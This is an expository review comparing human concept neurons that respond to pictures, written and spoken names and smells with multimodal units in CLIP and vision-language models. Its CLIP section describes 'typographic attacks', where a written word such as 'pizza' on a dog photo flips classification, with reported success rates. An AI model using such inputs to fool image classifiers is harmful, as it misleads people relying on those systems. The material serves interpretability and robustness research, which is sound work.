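Of the 132 neurons, 51 passed. One in the hippocampus fired to all seven pictures of Jennifer Aniston on her own and to none of the other 80 pictures. Another fired to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, photographs of her dressed as Catwoman, and the words "Halle Berry", but not to pictures of anyone else dressed as Catwoman. Eight of the 132 neurons (6%) responded to pictures of a person or thing and to its written name, but to no other name.

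A written name reaches the brain through the eyes, just as a photograph does. Those eight neurons responded to the same thing in two formats, but the experiment tested only one sense. The same limitation applies to the neurons in CLIP's image encoder, which researchers have compared with concept cells.

### Adding the spoken name

Quian Quiroga and three coauthors added spoken names in *Explicit Encoding of Multimodal Percepts by Single Neurons in the Human Brain* (2009). For each person or thing, patients saw three pictures and the written name, and heard a synthesized voice say the name. The recordings covered more than 750 neurons in seven patients, according to National Geographic's *Your brain on Oprah and Saddam*.

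*An extension of the localist representation theory* (Roy, 2013) quotes descriptions of two of these neurons. One, in the left hippocampus, fired to three pictures of the television host Oprah Winfrey and to her written and spoken name. It fired less strongly to the actress Whoopi Goldberg and had no other significant responses. The second, in the entorhinal cortex next to the hippocampus, responded to pictures of Saddam Hussein and to his written and spoken name, but to no other picture, text or sound. Other people's names are an essential control, because without them a neuron that fired to any voice or any written words would look like a concept cell.

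The 2009 paper also reports that such responses can develop within a day or two. Five neurons responded to one or more of the researchers, whom the patients had met only in the hospital.

With six presentations of each stimulus, researchers could detect a response to a name but couldn't compare it reliably with the response to a picture. In *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation*, Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020) used 30 presentations of each. They recorded 450 neurons in six patients, and 35 of the neurons responded. Some responded to more than one person, which gave 47 neuron-person pairs. In 36 of these pairs, the neuron tended to respond to different pictures of the person. Across all 47 pairs, neurons responded to the written name in 38%, to the spoken name in 45%, and to the pictures and both names in 28%.

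Even these neurons responded somewhat differently depending on how the person was presented. When two photographs of the same person both activated a neuron, the strength of the response differed significantly in 20% of cases and its timing in 8%. Between a photograph and the spoken name, the strength differed significantly in 37% of cases and the timing in 55%. So one could often tell from a neuron's activity whether the patient had seen the person or heard the name, but usually not which photograph the patient had seen.

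The most recent count is in *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* (Niediek, Reber and colleagues, 2026), which reports 314 neurons in 17 patients that each responded to exactly one picture. Of these, 86 also responded to the written name. The share that did so was 43% in the amygdala and 32% in the hippocampus, but only 12% in the parahippocampal cortex, a neighboring area that responds to places.

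| Recordings | Counted out of | Written name | Spoken name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 132 neurons that responded to a picture | 6% | not tested |
| 2020 | 47 combinations of a neuron and a person | 38% | 45% |
| 2026 | 314 neurons that responded to one picture | 27% | not tested |

The low figure for 2005 is partly due to the method. The 132 neurons include those from three sessions without any names, and a response had to meet a strict threshold based on only six presentations. In 2020, once a neuron had clearly responded to a person, the researchers lowered the threshold for the other stimuli from five standard deviations to four. The later counts suggest that a substantial minority of these neurons respond to both pictures and written names, rather than the "large proportion" described in a 2012 review by Quian Quiroga that Roy quotes.

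The 2005 and 2026 experiments also started with pictures, so they would miss a neuron that responds only to a name. The same bias led physiologists to overlook neurons in the cat that are driven by one sense and modulated by another. Of the 314 neurons that responded to a picture, 86 also responded to a name, but the share of name neurons that also respond to a picture could be quite different.

### The smell, the picture and the word

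Kehl, Mackay and colleagues (2024), in *Single-neuron representations of odours in the human brain*, tested smell instead of hearing. They presented 17 patients with 15 smells, eight times each, and an odorless control. In 20 of the 27 sessions, the patients then looked at pictures of the corresponding objects, such as an orange.

Kehl and colleagues tested 1,856 neurons with both smells and pictures. The firing of 321 depended on which smell the patient received, the firing of 185 depended on which picture, and 66 were in both groups. If the two properties were unrelated, only about 32 neurons would be in both (321 × 185 / 1,856). But a neuron that distinguishes both smells and pictures may prefer a different object in each, just as the opposite neurons in monkeys prefer different directions in different senses. To check for shared object preferences, the researchers trained a decoder to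 identify objects from the neurons' responses to smells and tested it on their responses to pictures, then did the reverse. In the amygdala, the decoder did better than chance both ways. It did so only one way in the piriform cortex, the main cortical area for smell, and neither way in the other areas.

One neuron in the amygdala fired to the smell of banana, a picture of a banana and the written word "banana". Patients saw the word as one of four possible answers when they had to name a smell. The analysis used only trials where the patient had just smelled something else, so the response to the word wasn't left over from the smell of banana. The neuron also fired to the smells of orange and anise, though apparently not to their pictures or names.

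Liking is a possible confound, because amygdala neurons in this study fired more to smells the patient liked. But a neuron that responded to liking should also have fired to pictures of other things the patient liked, and among the pictures this neuron responded selectively to the banana.

### Whether a name works through a mental image

Hearing a name such as "Oprah Winfrey" can make a patient picture the person's face, so a neuron that responds to the spoken name may be responding to that mental image rather than directly to the sound.

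This is plausible because a mental image can be enough to activate these neurons. Kreiman, Koch and Fried showed this in 2000, as Rey and colleagues describe in their 2014 review. When patients imagined a picture that had earlier activated a neuron, the neuron responded with the same selectivity as when they saw it. Niediek and colleagues found something similar when patients recalled a story built from a series of pictures. Concept cells in the hippocampus and amygdala fired more in the five seconds before their own picture appeared than in the five seconds before other pictures, although nothing related to that picture was on the screen.

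A mental image may accompany a name, just as a twitch accompanied every sound in the mouse recordings. Bimbard and colleagues could film the twitches, but a mental image is much harder to measure.

Responses in the medial temporal lobe typically begin about 300 milliseconds after a picture appears. In the 2020 recordings, responses to names came later than responses to pictures. This is some evidence that names activate the neurons through mental images, but we would expect a delay without imagery too, because a synthesized voice needs time to pronounce a name and the brain processes a written word differently from a face. Rey and colleagues think the timing differences probably arise because names and pictures reach these neurons from very different parts of the cortex.

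A better test would measure how long the response takes to begin once the patient has heard enough to recognize the name. It would compare this delay with the time the same patient needs to form an image on request. A response that came well before any image could form would be hard to attribute to imagery. Kehl and colleagues accept that they can't settle the question for smells, because they didn't include a task in which patients imagined a smell.

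The timing of the responses is stronger evidence against ordinary movement. Patients in the 2005 study pressed a key only after each picture had disappeared, at least a second after it first appeared. The neurons had started to respond about 700 milliseconds earlier. Movement is also unlikely because the responses were so selective. The patient would have to move in a particular way for Halle Berry and her name, and for nobody else.

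Visual imagery is a serious alternative to the claim that signals from hearing reach the neuron without passing through a visual image. But most researchers in this field make a different claim, that the neuron is active when the patient has a particular person or thing in mind and that this activity helps to form and retrieve memories. Imagining Winfrey's face is one way of having her in mind, so on this view a neuron that responds through imagery is still responding to the concept.

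### Association and the small number of concepts tested

The Winfrey neuron's weaker response to Whoopi Goldberg suggests another explanation. Many of these neurons respond to things that are associated with each other. The 2014 review by Rey and colleagues describes one neuron that fired to both Jennifer Aniston and Lisa Kudrow, who starred in the same series, and another that fired to both Luke Skywalker and Yoda. A third responded to both Prince William and Kate Middleton a month before their wedding. People also learn to associate names with faces, so the Winfrey neuron might respond to her name for the same reason that another neuron responds to Yoda as well as Luke.

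Some of the pairs also look alike, such as the Eiffel Tower and the Leaning Tower of Pisa. Cao (2025) contrasts two models of how neurons represent faces. In the feature-based model, a neuron responds to many faces that share features such as shape and skin tone. In the exemplar-based model, it responds to one individual whatever the picture looks like. Association could explain both why a neuron responds to two actresses and why it responds to a face and a spoken name, whereas shared features could explain only the first.

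The Winfrey neuron responded less to an associated person than to Winfrey, but in general this difference seems to be small. Rey and colleagues compared pairs of photographs of the same person with pairs from an earlier dataset, in which a neuron had responded to photographs of two different people or things. The strength of the response differed significantly in 14% of the earlier pairs, compared with 20% of the same-person pairs. Only the timing of the response distinguished the two sets, differing about twice as often in the earlier pairs. A strong response to a name is therefore weak evidence that the neuron represents the person rather than a group of associated things.

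This is difficult to resolve because each experiment tests only a small number of concepts. The 2014 review cites an estimate, which it treats as an upper bound, that each neuron in the medial temporal lobe responds to between 50 and 150 people or things. Suppose a patient knows 10,000 people and things, and a neuron responds to 100 of them, or 1%. If researchers find the neuron with one picture and then test it with 11 unrelated ones, it will respond to none of the 11 about 90% of the time (0.99¹¹ ≈ 0.90).

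The sleep study used at most 12 pictures in its evening and morning tests. Of the 339 neurons that responded to any of them, 314 (93%) responded to exactly one. The result would be nearly the same whether each neuron responded to one thing or a hundred.

Roy argues that concept cells are "grandmother cells", meaning single neurons that each represent one complex thing. Quian Quiroga and colleagues reject this, partly because some of the neurons they recorded responded to more than one person. They also point out that a half-hour session with about a hundred pictures is unlikely to include a neuron's only effective stimulus. They found effective pictures easily, which suggests that each neuron has several.

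A neuron can respond to several people and still respond to each of them through both sight and hearing. One neuron in the 2020 recordings responded to three television celebrities, and to all three pictures, the written name and the spoken name of each. The evidence that an "Oprah Winfrey neuron" responds only to her is therefore weaker than the evidence that it responds both when the patient sees her and when the patient hears her name.

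### When the picture and the perception differ

The experiments so far presented pictures and names one at a time, which rules out more explanations than presenting matching pairs would. If a neuron responds to Winfrey's picture in silence and to her spoken name without a picture, it can't depend on the picture alone or the name alone, and it doesn't need both at once. But separate presentation doesn't show whether the neuron adds the two inputs or responds fully to either one and gains nothing from the other. It also doesn't show how the neuron responds when the picture and name conflict.

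Several experiments have separated what reaches a patient's eyes from what the patient perceives. In flash suppression, a patient first looks at a picture with one eye, and then a different picture suddenly appears to the other eye. The patient sees only the new picture, although the first eye is still shown the old one. Rey and colleagues report in their 2014 review that neurons in the medial temporal lobe followed what patients perceived rather than what reached their eyes. In another experiment, researchers flashed a picture so briefly that the patient recognized it on some trials and not on others. The neurons fired only when the patient recognized it, although the picture and its duration were the same.

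Patients' mistakes can also separate stimulus from perception. One patient in the 2005 experiment thought that photographs of the Baha'i Temple showed the Sydney Opera House. A cluster of neurons responded to both buildings and to the words "Sydney Opera", but not to the words "Eiffel Tower". The responses may have reflected what the patient believed, but the buildings evidently looked alike to the patient, so visual similarity could also explain why the neurons responded to both.

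The smell recordings are more systematic. Patients chose the wrong name for about a quarter of the smells. Activity in the hippocampus usually predicted the name the patient chose better than it predicted the actual smell. In the piriform cortex it was the other way around.

As Roy describes their experiment, Cerf and colleagues (2010) first found four neurons in each patient that responded to four different pictures. On each trial, they showed the patient one of these pictures, the target, followed by an equal mixture of the target and one of the others. The patient had to make the target clearer by thinking about it. Every 100 milliseconds, a computer compared the neurons' activity and made one picture clearer and the other fainter, depending on which neuron was more active.

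Patients made the target fully visible in 596 of 864 trials (69%). They ended up with the wrong picture in 202 and ran out of time in 66. If thinking had made no difference, we would expect about as many wrong pictures as right ones, so attention to one picture clearly affected the neurons. But once a picture became clearer, it would itself activate its neuron more, and the computer would then make it clearer still. The 69% is therefore a poor measure of how strongly attention alone affects a neuron.

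Roy counts activation by thought as evidence that these neurons are multimodal. But thought isn't a second sense, and a neuron with only visual input might also become active when a patient imagines a face.

None of these competing-picture experiments tested one sense against another. They show that a neuron can follow what a patient perceives or attends to, but not whether a picture of Winfrey or the spoken name of Hussein would influence the neuron more if the patient received both at once. The closest case is the trial in which a patient smells something other than banana and then reads "banana", but the smell came first and Kehl and colleagues weren't testing a conflict.

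A direct test would record the Winfrey neuron while pairing pictures of Winfrey and Hussein with their spoken names, in all four combinations. The average spike counts would give the main effects of picture and name, and their interaction. If the neuron fired less to Winfrey's picture with Hussein's name than with her own, her name might be adding to the response, or his might be suppressing it. Suppression is plausible because the Aniston neuron didn't respond to photographs of Aniston with Brad Pitt, although the neuron that responded to Prince William and Kate Middleton also responded to a picture of them together. Showing Winfrey's picture with an unfamiliar name would help distinguish the two explanations.

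## Written words inside pictures: CLIP's neurons and the conflict tests, 2021 to 2026

Like concept cells, the "multimodal neurons" that researchers reported in CLIP in 2021 respond to both pictures and written names. The researchers also found that a written word can override the rest of a picture. An experimenter can therefore easily set the two formats against each other, for example by putting the word "pizza" on a photograph of a dog and recording whether CLIP labels it "pizza" or "dog".

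*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* and the conflict experiments that followed it put both the word and whatever it conflicts with in the image, so they test responses to different formats rather than different input channels.

### The spider neuron

Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, was the first to notice that the model was learning to read. Michael Petrov and Gabriel Goh then found a "Spider-Man" neuron by looking at the images that activated CLIP's neurons most. This neuron, number 244 in the penultimate layer of the mid-sized CLIP model RN50-x4, responds to photographs of spiders and of Spider-Man in costume, to comics and spider-themed icons, and to an image of the word "spider". Goh and colleagues contrast it with a neuron in an older image classifier, Inception v1, that responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text.

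Besides looking at the images that activated each neuron most, the researchers used feature visualization, which repeatedly adjusts the pixels of an image to increase a neuron's activation. They also rendered English words as images and recorded which words activated each neuron most. In a sample of 50 neurons from one layer, they judged 76% interpretable. Another 18% responded to several unrelated things, and they couldn't interpret the remaining 6%.

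The images of rendered words are the best evidence that a neuron responds to a name, because they contain nothing else. Photographs from the internet often combine formats, as when a picture of a political rally shows a politician's face along with his name on a sign.

The feature visualizations are weaker evidence. Visualizing a neuron that responds to several kinds of image tends to produce a muddled picture, so Goh and colleagues added a term that favors a chosen theme, such as faces or text. A visualization with the text theme shows which letters would activate the neuron, but not how strongly. Some letters may appear even for a neuron that barely responds to words, because the added term favors text.

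For a few neurons, they also examined images from the whole range of activations rather than only the top. They divided the range into equal intervals, sampled images from each, and had a person label the images without seeing the activations. They labeled about 650 images this way for a Donald Trump neuron. More than 90% of the images with activations above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. People who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence, activated the neuron more weakly.

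Examining weaker activations made a bigger difference for a neuron that responds to East Africa. Its strongest activations came from flags, country names and other national symbols, but its medium activations, which are much more common, seemed to depend mostly on people's ethnicity. A list of top images would not have shown this. Goh and colleagues point out that the labels show what a picture is likely to contain when a neuron is highly active, but not how many pictures of Trump or East Africa leave the corresponding neuron inactive.

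Many of these neurons also respond to things associated with their main subject, as did the human neuron that responded to Oprah Winfrey and more weakly to Whoopi Goldberg. A Barack Obama neuron responds to Michelle Obama, and a "morning" neuron to images of breakfast. CLIP represents most of the people it recognizes with combinations of neurons, not a separate neuron for each person. Goh and colleagues therefore avoid the term "concept neuron", which they think could lead people to read too much into these units. They compare the units to the topics that word embeddings capture.

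### What all word images have in common

Two images of different words both show black letters on a white background. If researchers compare the images, this shared background can make the words seem far more closely related than they are.

When Goh and colleagues studied biased associations in CLIP, the activations for images of the words "Terrorism" and "Muslim" had a cosine similarity of about 0.98, where 1 is the maximum. They then subtracted the average activation for images of 10,000 English words from the activation for each word. After this correction, the similarity between "Terrorist" and "Muslims" was 0.52. This was still the highest value for any word that didn't contain "terror", so the bias is real, but most of the 0.98 came from activation that images of words have in common.

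A simplified calculation shows how little the raw number reveals. Suppose that the vector for each word image is c + u, where c is common to all word images and u is specific to the word. Suppose also that every u has the same length and is perpendicular to c. If r is the cosine between the specific parts of two words, the cosine between the whole vectors is

(|c|² + r|u|²) / (|c|² + |u|²)

The two reported similarities are for slightly different pairs of words, but if they applied to the same pair, r would be 0.52 and the whole expression would be 0.98. The specific part would make up about 4% of each vector's squared length. Two words with nothing in common (r = 0) would still have a raw similarity of about 0.96, only 0.02 lower than a strongly associated pair.

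The same problem can affect a single unit. A unit that is active for an image of the word "spider" may be responding to any black letters on white. Goh and colleagues largely avoided this by ranking many words for each neuron, since a neuron that responded to letters in general wouldn't have top words on a single theme. Researchers who compare a unit's response to a word with its response to a photograph need to subtract a separate average for each format. These averages serve the same purpose as the baseline in the superior colliculus recordings.

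### Names that share letters

Some of CLIP's neurons combine things that have nothing in common except part of their names. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. Another responds to actors and velociraptors. An "angel" neuron also responds to the words "Los Angeles" and to pictures of California on a map, apparently because the city's name is spelled like "angel".

Goh and colleagues call these neurons "conjoined" and suggest several explanations. CLIP may have been unable to distinguish the words early in training, or may still be unable to distinguish them reliably in some fonts. Joining the concepts may also let CLIP efficiently store many of them in few neurons. They don't rule out coincidence, because CLIP has thousands of neurons and any two concepts can overlap in many ways.

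Spelling also affects the representation as a whole. After subtracting the average word image, Goh and colleagues looked for the words whose images were most similar to that of "France". The closest included "French" and "Paris", but also "Francis", "Sans" and "Pairs". In a standard word embedding, the closest words were other countries, such as Austria and Belgium. Some neurons, such as one for words ending in "-ing", respond only to spelling.

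Other neurons respond to words that share a meaning but few letters. A "positivity" neuron responds to images of "Thank You", "Merci", "Danke" and "Gracias". Spelling can't easily explain this, but all four are common on greeting cards, so the neuron might have learned them from similar pictures. The researchers found no word in a non-Latin script that CLIP could connect to a meaning. Images of Japanese or Arabic text activated the neurons for the region but not those for the word's meaning.

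One could check whether the spider neuron responds to meaning rather than letters by comparing its responses to "tarantula" and "cider". "Tarantula" is related to "spider" in meaning but looks quite different, while "cider" has an unrelated meaning but shares most of the letters in "spider".

### A misleading word as an incongruent pair

A photograph of a dog with "pizza" written on it is an incongruent pair. Goh and colleagues call such an image a "typographic attack", because the word can cause CLIP to misclassify the picture. In one example, the model's top answer for a photograph changed from "Chihuahua", with a probability of 17.5%, to "pizza", at 83.7%, when the word was added.

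The researchers measured how often added words changed the model's classification of 1,000 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. Without added words, the model classified 74.2% of the images correctly. Adding "trash" changed the classification to "waste container" for 95.4% of images, and "shark" changed it to "great white shark" for 62.2%. "Meow" changed it to "Siamese cat" for 46.5%, and "$$$" changed it to "piggy bank" for 36.4%. The researchers had looked for words that were likely to work, either from the neurons' responses to text or by trying short class names, so these rates aren't typical.

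The classifier in this test was a set of weights on CLIP's activations, fitted to labeled photographs. It had no access to the class names, so the written word "trash" could favor "waste container" only by producing some of the same activations as photographs of bins. This is evidence that words and pictures share part of their representation. It isn't conclusive, because some photographs of bins have "trash" written on them, and the weights may reflect the word as well as the object.

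Goh and colleagues also gave CLIP a version of the Stroop test, in which people name the ink color of a word that spells a different color. The mismatch makes people answer more slowly and make more mistakes. CLIP can't take longer over a harder image, and it had a very high error rate.

A changed classification doesn't show what any single unit does, because it depends on many units together. For example, an encoder could have one unit for dogs and one for cats, each with an activation of 1 for a picture of its animal and 2 for the animal's written name. If the model chooses the animal with the higher total, it classifies a picture of a cat with the word "dog" as a dog, by 2 to 1. A second encoder could have two units for each animal, one with an activation of 1 for the picture only and one with an activation of 2 for the word only. The two encoders would give the same totals for every combination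 of picture and word, even though only the first has units that respond to both formats. To tell them apart, a researcher has to record the units.

### The picture-word benchmark

People are slower to name a picture that has a misleading word on it, and slower still when the word is related in meaning, such as "cat" on a picture of a dog. Psychologists usually explain this by assuming that words and pictures activate shared representations of meaning, which then compete. Lemesle, Sawayama and colleagues (2022), in *Language-Biased Image Classification*, tested whether the same is true of CLIP.

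The researchers put each of 150 words on each of 274 images, which gave 41,100 combinations. Twelve of the words named broad categories, such as "animal", and 138 named specific things, such as "dog". CLIP had to choose either a broad or a specific label for each image, and the researchers counted how often adding a word changed its choice.

| Word on the image | Choosing a broad label | Choosing a specific label |
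|---|---|---|
| Broad word | 92.8% changed | 41.2% changed |
| Specific word | 28.3% changed | 74.0% changed |

CLIP usually changed its answer when the word was one of the available labels, and still did so fairly often when it wasn't. In those cases, some of the new labels were related to the word, which suggests CLIP uses more than the spelling. But these figures count any change, including those caused by the letters covering part of the object.

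For the main test, Lemesle and colleagues used a separate word embedding to measure how similar in meaning each word was to CLIP's original label. If CLIP worked as people do, related words should have changed its answer more often than unrelated ones, but the similarities were distributed in much the same way whether or not the answer had changed. Similarity in spelling made no difference either. The researchers found the same pattern in six versions of CLIP's image encoder, including the one that contains the spider neuron, and conclude that the encoder represents written words separately from pictures.

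The test doesn't rule out shared units, although its result seems to contradict the 2021 findings. In the first imaginary encoder, every unit responds to both formats, and the word "dog" would outweigh a picture by 2 to 1 whether the picture showed a cat or a bridge. Relatedness matters only when the word and picture are closely matched, and at a rate of 92.8% few answers are left to change.

Lemesle and colleagues also compared the encoder's outputs for pairs of images, with and without a word. Adding the same word to every image made the outputs more alike, but images in the same category still formed clusters. The word "animal" didn't seem to affect animals differently from anything else, which they take as further evidence of separate representations. However, a word with a strong effect could hide such a difference. Suppose that pictures from different categories have perpendicular vectors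 of length 1, and the word adds a vector of length 3. If the word's vector is perpendicular to both pictures' vectors, the dissimilarity between an animal and a scene falls from 1 to 0.10. If it points in the same direction as pictures of animals, the dissimilarity falls to 0.05. The difference between these two results is small enough that it could easily go unnoticed.

A further experiment shows how much the answer depends on CLIP's text encoder, which processes the labels. The usual label was "a photo of a dog", with other nouns in place of "dog". When the labels instead mentioned a word printed over a picture of the thing, specific words changed 63% to 70% of specific answers. The figure rose to between 78% and 88% when the labels described the written word rather than the picture. It fell to 35% when every label also stated which word was on the image. The image encoder never receives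 the labels, so its units had the same activations each time. Most of the pictures that CLIP had apparently misread therefore still had enough information in their vectors to identify the object.

### Word against ink color

In the experiments with photographs, the word and the object are in different places, and the word may hide part of the object. The Stroop test avoids both problems because the word and its color belong to the same letters. Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, made 100 images by writing each of ten color words in each of ten colors. They compared each image with ten sentences about the word, such as "The text says red", and separately with ten about the ink, such as "The text is written in red color". They took the sentence most similar to the image as the model's answer.

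CLIP identified both the word and the ink color correctly in all ten congruent images, so those images revealed no problem. In the 90 incongruent images, it identified the word 97.8% of the time and the ink color only 20.0% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. On a larger set of 23,338 images with varied backgrounds, tones and brightness, the figures were 99.5% and 15.9%. SigLIP-2, a newer model of the same type, identified every word in the smaller set but only 5% or 6% of the ink colors, which is worse than guessing.

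The researchers varied how easy the word was to read. At high contrast, CLIP's answer about the ink color matched the written word in 88% of incongruent images and the ink in 12%. At low contrast, the figures were 68% and 32%. When the letters blended into the background completely, CLIP identified the color every time, so it has no general difficulty with color.

They also replaced the color words with made-up words such as "GREL" and "GRIV", keeping the letters the same size and in the same position. CLIP then matched the ink color in 78% of images, so the presence of letters alone doesn't prevent it from identifying their color. Testing real words that don't name colors, such as "table", would show whether the interference requires a competing color name or only a familiar word.

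The wording of the test sentences may also cause errors. "The text is written in red color" contains the word "red", so the model may match it to an image of the word "red" whatever color the letters are. As with the photographs, a wrong answer doesn't mean the image encoder lacks the information.

Results from models that write their own answers support this. Asked "What color is the word in this image?", BLIP-2 gave both the word and its ink color for 31.1% of incongruent images, for example by saying that the word "blue" was written in red. LLaVA gave the ink color in 54.4%, while Kosmos-2 never did. Qwen2-VL answered correctly 60.0% of the time when asked for the ink color, but only 31.1% when a longer prompt also included an instruction to ignore the word. Across nine other versions of the question, accuracy ranged from 24% to 97%, so almost every ink color could be recovered from the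 same images with the best wording.

Teker and colleagues searched CLIP's image vectors for the cause of the bias. They averaged the vectors for all images containing a given word, and for all images in a given ink, and kept the dimensions that responded consistently. The word vectors were about twice as long as the ink vectors (6.36 against 2.99), and the ink vectors were very similar to one another (average cosine 0.79). They then edited image vectors by subtracting the vector for one word or ink and adding another. Changing the word made the image more similar to the sentence for the new word every time, but changing the ink worked only 36.7% of the time.

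Subtracting one vector from another removes whatever the two share, so the white background doesn't explain this result. But the ink edits were smaller than the word edits. Based on the average length and cosine above, a typical change of ink color moves the image vector by about 1.9. A change of word would move it by about 4.1 if the word vectors were as similar to each other as the ink vectors, and they were less similar, which makes the change larger. Some of the difference in results may therefore reflect the smaller ink edits. Teker and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates how well ink color can be changed, since color information may be spread more widely.

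CLIP doesn't always follow the word. In a set of more realistic generated pictures, it followed the word on a red exit sign but the color of a green stop sign. According to the researchers, the result depended on whether the word or the color was more prominent.

### The attention heads that carry words

None of these results shows where in the network the word has its effect. Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Dyslexify*, using versions of CLIP with a vision transformer. In this kind of encoder, an extra class token collects information from the image-patch tokens, layer by layer, and becomes the vector that represents the whole image. Attention heads carry this information, working in parallel within each layer and each drawing on different tokens.

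The researchers added a wrong class name at a random position in each photograph in a large set. At every layer, they then trained two simple classifiers on the class token, one to identify the object and one to identify the word. Accuracy for the object rose gradually through the network. Accuracy for the word stayed low through the early layers, rose sharply in the second half and ended above 99%. The class token therefore contains information about both, but it receives most of the information about the word in the later layers.

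A classifier can find information that the model doesn't use, so Hufe and colleagues also ablated heads. They ranked the heads by the share of attention from the class token that went to patches containing text. They then went down the ranking, kept each ablation that improved object classification on images with wrong words, and stopped before accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1%. This selected 8 of the 144 heads in the smallest model, ViT-B, and 24 to 29 in each of the four larger ones. They cut only what these heads sent to the class token.

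For comparison, they also used software to detect and blur the words in the images. The table gives the percentage of objects that two of the models classified correctly.

| | ViT-B, no added word | ViT-B, wrong word | ViT-G, no added word | ViT-G, wrong word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.4 | 46.9 | 83.2 | 46.7 |
| Words blurred | 74.3 | 68.5 | 83.2 | 79.6 |
| Heads ablated | 75.0 | 66.8 | 82.6 | 68.8 |

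The blurred images help separate the effect of the word from that of covering part of the picture. In ViT-B, adding a word lowered accuracy by 27 percentage points, and blurring it recovered about 22. The remaining 6 or so were probably lost because part of the picture was hidden or because the software missed some words. Ablating eight heads recovered 92% as much as blurring, so most of the word's effect in ViT-B passed through those heads. In ViT-G, ablating 29 heads recovered only 67% as much, which suggests that words also reach the class token by other routes.

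Some improvement on these images was guaranteed, because the researchers selected heads whose ablation improved accuracy on them. Tests not used in the selection are more convincing. ViT-B's accuracy rose from 54% to 85% on 180 photographs of objects with handwritten notes attached, and fell from 56% to 25% on a word-recognition test. The ablation removed much of the model's ability to read but barely changed its accuracy on ordinary photographs.

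The head with the highest text score in ViT-B attended more to patches in images with added wrong words, but also in some of the original photographs, which turned out to contain watermarks or copyright notices. A classifier that Hufe and colleagues trained to detect the added words was worse at detecting real text. It separated the two sets of images perfectly but labeled many photographs with real text as having none. It had learned something peculiar to the artificial words, so its perfect score was misleading as a measure of text detection.

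These heads show that information about words and pictures reaches the class token partly by different routes, much as signals from the eyes and ears reach the superior colliculus separately. A unit in a later layer can still respond to both, so these heads are not evidence against such units.

### Whether the heads read

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, object to Hufe and colleagues' ranking because a head can attend to a patch of text without passing on any information about the word. They trained a network similar to a sparse autoencoder on the output of each head to get a set of sparse features for that head. They then scored the features in two ways that don't require labeled images.

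A feature's clarity score is the average cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of the images that activate it most. The score is high for a mallard feature, whose images all show similar ducks, and low for a text feature, whose images may show a book, a watermark and a product label. The text attribution score uses images with text added at one edge. It measures whether paying more attention to the patches with text would increase the feature's activation more than paying more attention to the other patches. Each head's score is the average over its features. In the later layers, heads with high text attribution tended to have low clarity.

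Liu and colleagues suppressed the heads with the highest text attribution in five versions of CLIP. Average accuracy on objects with handwritten notes rose from 45.6% to 75.8%, compared with 63.7% in their own run of the Dyslexify method. Accuracy on ordinary images fell from 81.5% to 81.1%. The attribution scores are more useful for choosing a group of heads than for predicting the effect of each one. When they suppressed heads individually, the correlation between the text attribution ranking and the actual effect was 0.57 in the B/16 model and 0.35 in the H/14 model.

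They also repeated the text attribution test with scrambled letter shapes in place of real words. The two rankings of heads correlated at 0.978 in B/16 and 0.794 in H/14, though the ranking should have changed if the heads responded to words as words. The scrambled letters also predicted the effect of suppressing a head slightly better than real words did. These heads respond to the look of writing, whether or not it is readable. In B/16, even a plain rectangle or a blank strip at the edge gave a fairly similar prediction, so some of its "text" heads may simply respond to borders.

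This is compatible with the Stroop results, where "RED" and "GREL" had very different effects, because the two measurements concern different stages. A head can carry information about any letter shapes to the class token, and the effect on the answer can still depend on whether those shapes form a word that matches one of the labels. The heads are necessary for much of CLIP's reading, but a high score doesn't show that a head itself distinguishes one word from another.

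Shared content affected the clarity score, much as the white background had affected the word images in 2021. When Liu and colleagues added words from a set of only five to the images they used for scoring, many images that activated a text feature contained the same word. CLIP's similarity scores for these images were high, so the text feature looked as coherent as a feature for ducks. The correlation between the clarity ranking and the effect of suppressing each head fell from 0.61 to 0.17 in B/16 and from 0.28 to zero in H/14. Measuring similarity with DINOv2, an image model trained without language, gave correlations of 0.59 and 0.28 for the same sets of images, so the problem was in the similarity measurement rather than the features.

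Both groups mainly studied how information about written words reaches the class token. Hufe and colleagues note that this may limit their method in models such as LLaVA, which also use the patch tokens. Ablating what a head sends to the class token leaves any information about a word in the patch tokens, where the language model can still use it. Liu and colleagues found text features in the image encoders of three such models, from the Qwen, InternVL and Gemma families. One feature in InternVL was active for typewriter keys, computer keyboards, lettering engraved on bottles and stamped metal. It seems to respond to the format of writing rather than to any concept the writing names.

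## Sorting the units of language models that also read images, 2023 to 2026

A unit in a language model that also reads images can depend on typed text as well as on the picture, unlike a unit in CLIP's image encoder. Since 2023, researchers have tried to sort these units into types, usually visual, text and multimodal. Some score each unit by how strongly it pushes the model toward a particular word, while others look at where in the token sequence it is active. Both approaches find units related to a concept, but neither directly measures which input the units depend on.

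### Scoring a unit by the word it helps produce

Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) studied an image-captioning model in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*. The model combined BEIT, an image encoder trained only on images, with GPT-J, a language model trained only on text. A linear projection, trained on captioned images, converted each image into 196 image tokens for GPT-J, whose weights stayed fixed.

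For each picture, they took the first noun in the model's caption and gave every unit in GPT-J's feed-forward layers the score

g = Z × ∂y/∂Z

Here Z is the unit's value after the model has processed the image tokens, and y is the noun's logit, the number that determines how likely the model is to produce that noun. The derivative is the rate at which the logit changes with Z. If Z is 2 and the derivative is 0.3, the score is 0.6, a rough estimate of how far the logit would fall if the unit's value dropped to zero.

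To find the words most associated with a unit, the researchers converted its output weights into a ranking of the vocabulary. Unit 2019 in layer 14, for example, was active on horses in pictures, and its top-ranked words included "horses", "racing" and "ponies". The researchers did this for the 100 highest-scoring units in each of 1,000 pictures and kept the half whose top-ranked words were mostly real English words. These words matched the pictures almost as well as the model's own captions did, with an average similarity score of 23.4 for the words and 23.6 for the captions. When the words were paired with random pictures, the average was 21.7.

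The vocabulary items closest to the image tokens matched the picture no better than those closest to random vectors. Schwettmann and colleagues conclude that GPT-J's layers, not the projection, convert pictures into words.

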